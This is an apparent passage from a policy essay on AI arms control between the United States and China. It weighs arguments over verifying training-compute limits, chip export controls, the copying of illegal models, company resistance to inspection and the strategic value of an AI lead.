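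Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, calling it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article, working from a conversation with one of them. They also expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law, and would prefer to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

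Ford is pessimistic for a related reason. Most of the missile features that Cold War negotiators wanted to limit were comparatively easy to see, while an AI system's important abilities may lie deep in its software. A country that let inspectors examine a model's parameters would in effect be giving them the weapon. Ford said he had "no idea" how to verify a treaty on weaponised AI while private companies were so busy developing the technology.

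These are strong objections to limits on what AI systems can do or how people use them. Fujimoto and Benz, who support arms control for military AI, share part of the concern. Nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards, but AI researchers have no comparable way to tell whether a system will cause harm.

The objections are weaker against a limit on training compute, which depends on chips, electricity and time. Large data centres are hard to hide completely, and few companies make the chips. Dodge and Hochberg deny that computing hours can be inspected or limited. Yet the export controls they favour also require the American government to know where advanced chips go. Export controls can work by stopping sales, while a treaty requires checks inside China. But smuggling undermines both, and Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that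 existing controls leak. They also cite estimates that the American advantage in key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If China learns to make enough advanced chips itself, chips will be harder both to count and to withhold.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of what governments want to control. A kiloton was the same in 1990 as in 1974, but Daley notes that better algorithms could let a developer stay below a compute limit and still build a model it was meant to prevent. Developers can also add abilities to a finished model without retraining it, by letting it use more compute on each answer. The two governments would therefore have to keep revising the limit, and each revision could start a new dispute.

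The Soviet Union could correct its violation at Krasnoyarsk by tearing down the radar, and American satellites could watch. An illegal AI model, however, can be copied, and no inspector could confirm that a country had deleted every copy. A finding made after training might justify a penalty, but it could not reliably undo the breach. Deadlines and monitoring during training are therefore much more important for AI than they were for a radar that took years to build.

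Private companies also complicate disputes because they hold most of the evidence. Governments would need laws requiring them to keep records and admit inspectors. The companies might resist, as the drug company Pfizer did when Russian teams wanted to visit its sites. Evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes would make access more routine, but they would help most in a dispute if both countries had them.

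The most serious difference from Cold War arms control may be the value of a lead. Both sides then had so many missiles that a small secret addition would have changed little. Daley's argument assumes that neither country expects a temporary lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. If the leading country did expect that, it would have little reason to give its rival a warning that would help it catch up. A missed violation could also matter far more than an extra missile did. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible to stay ahead, and if American leaders take their advice, these procedures are unlikely to be tried.
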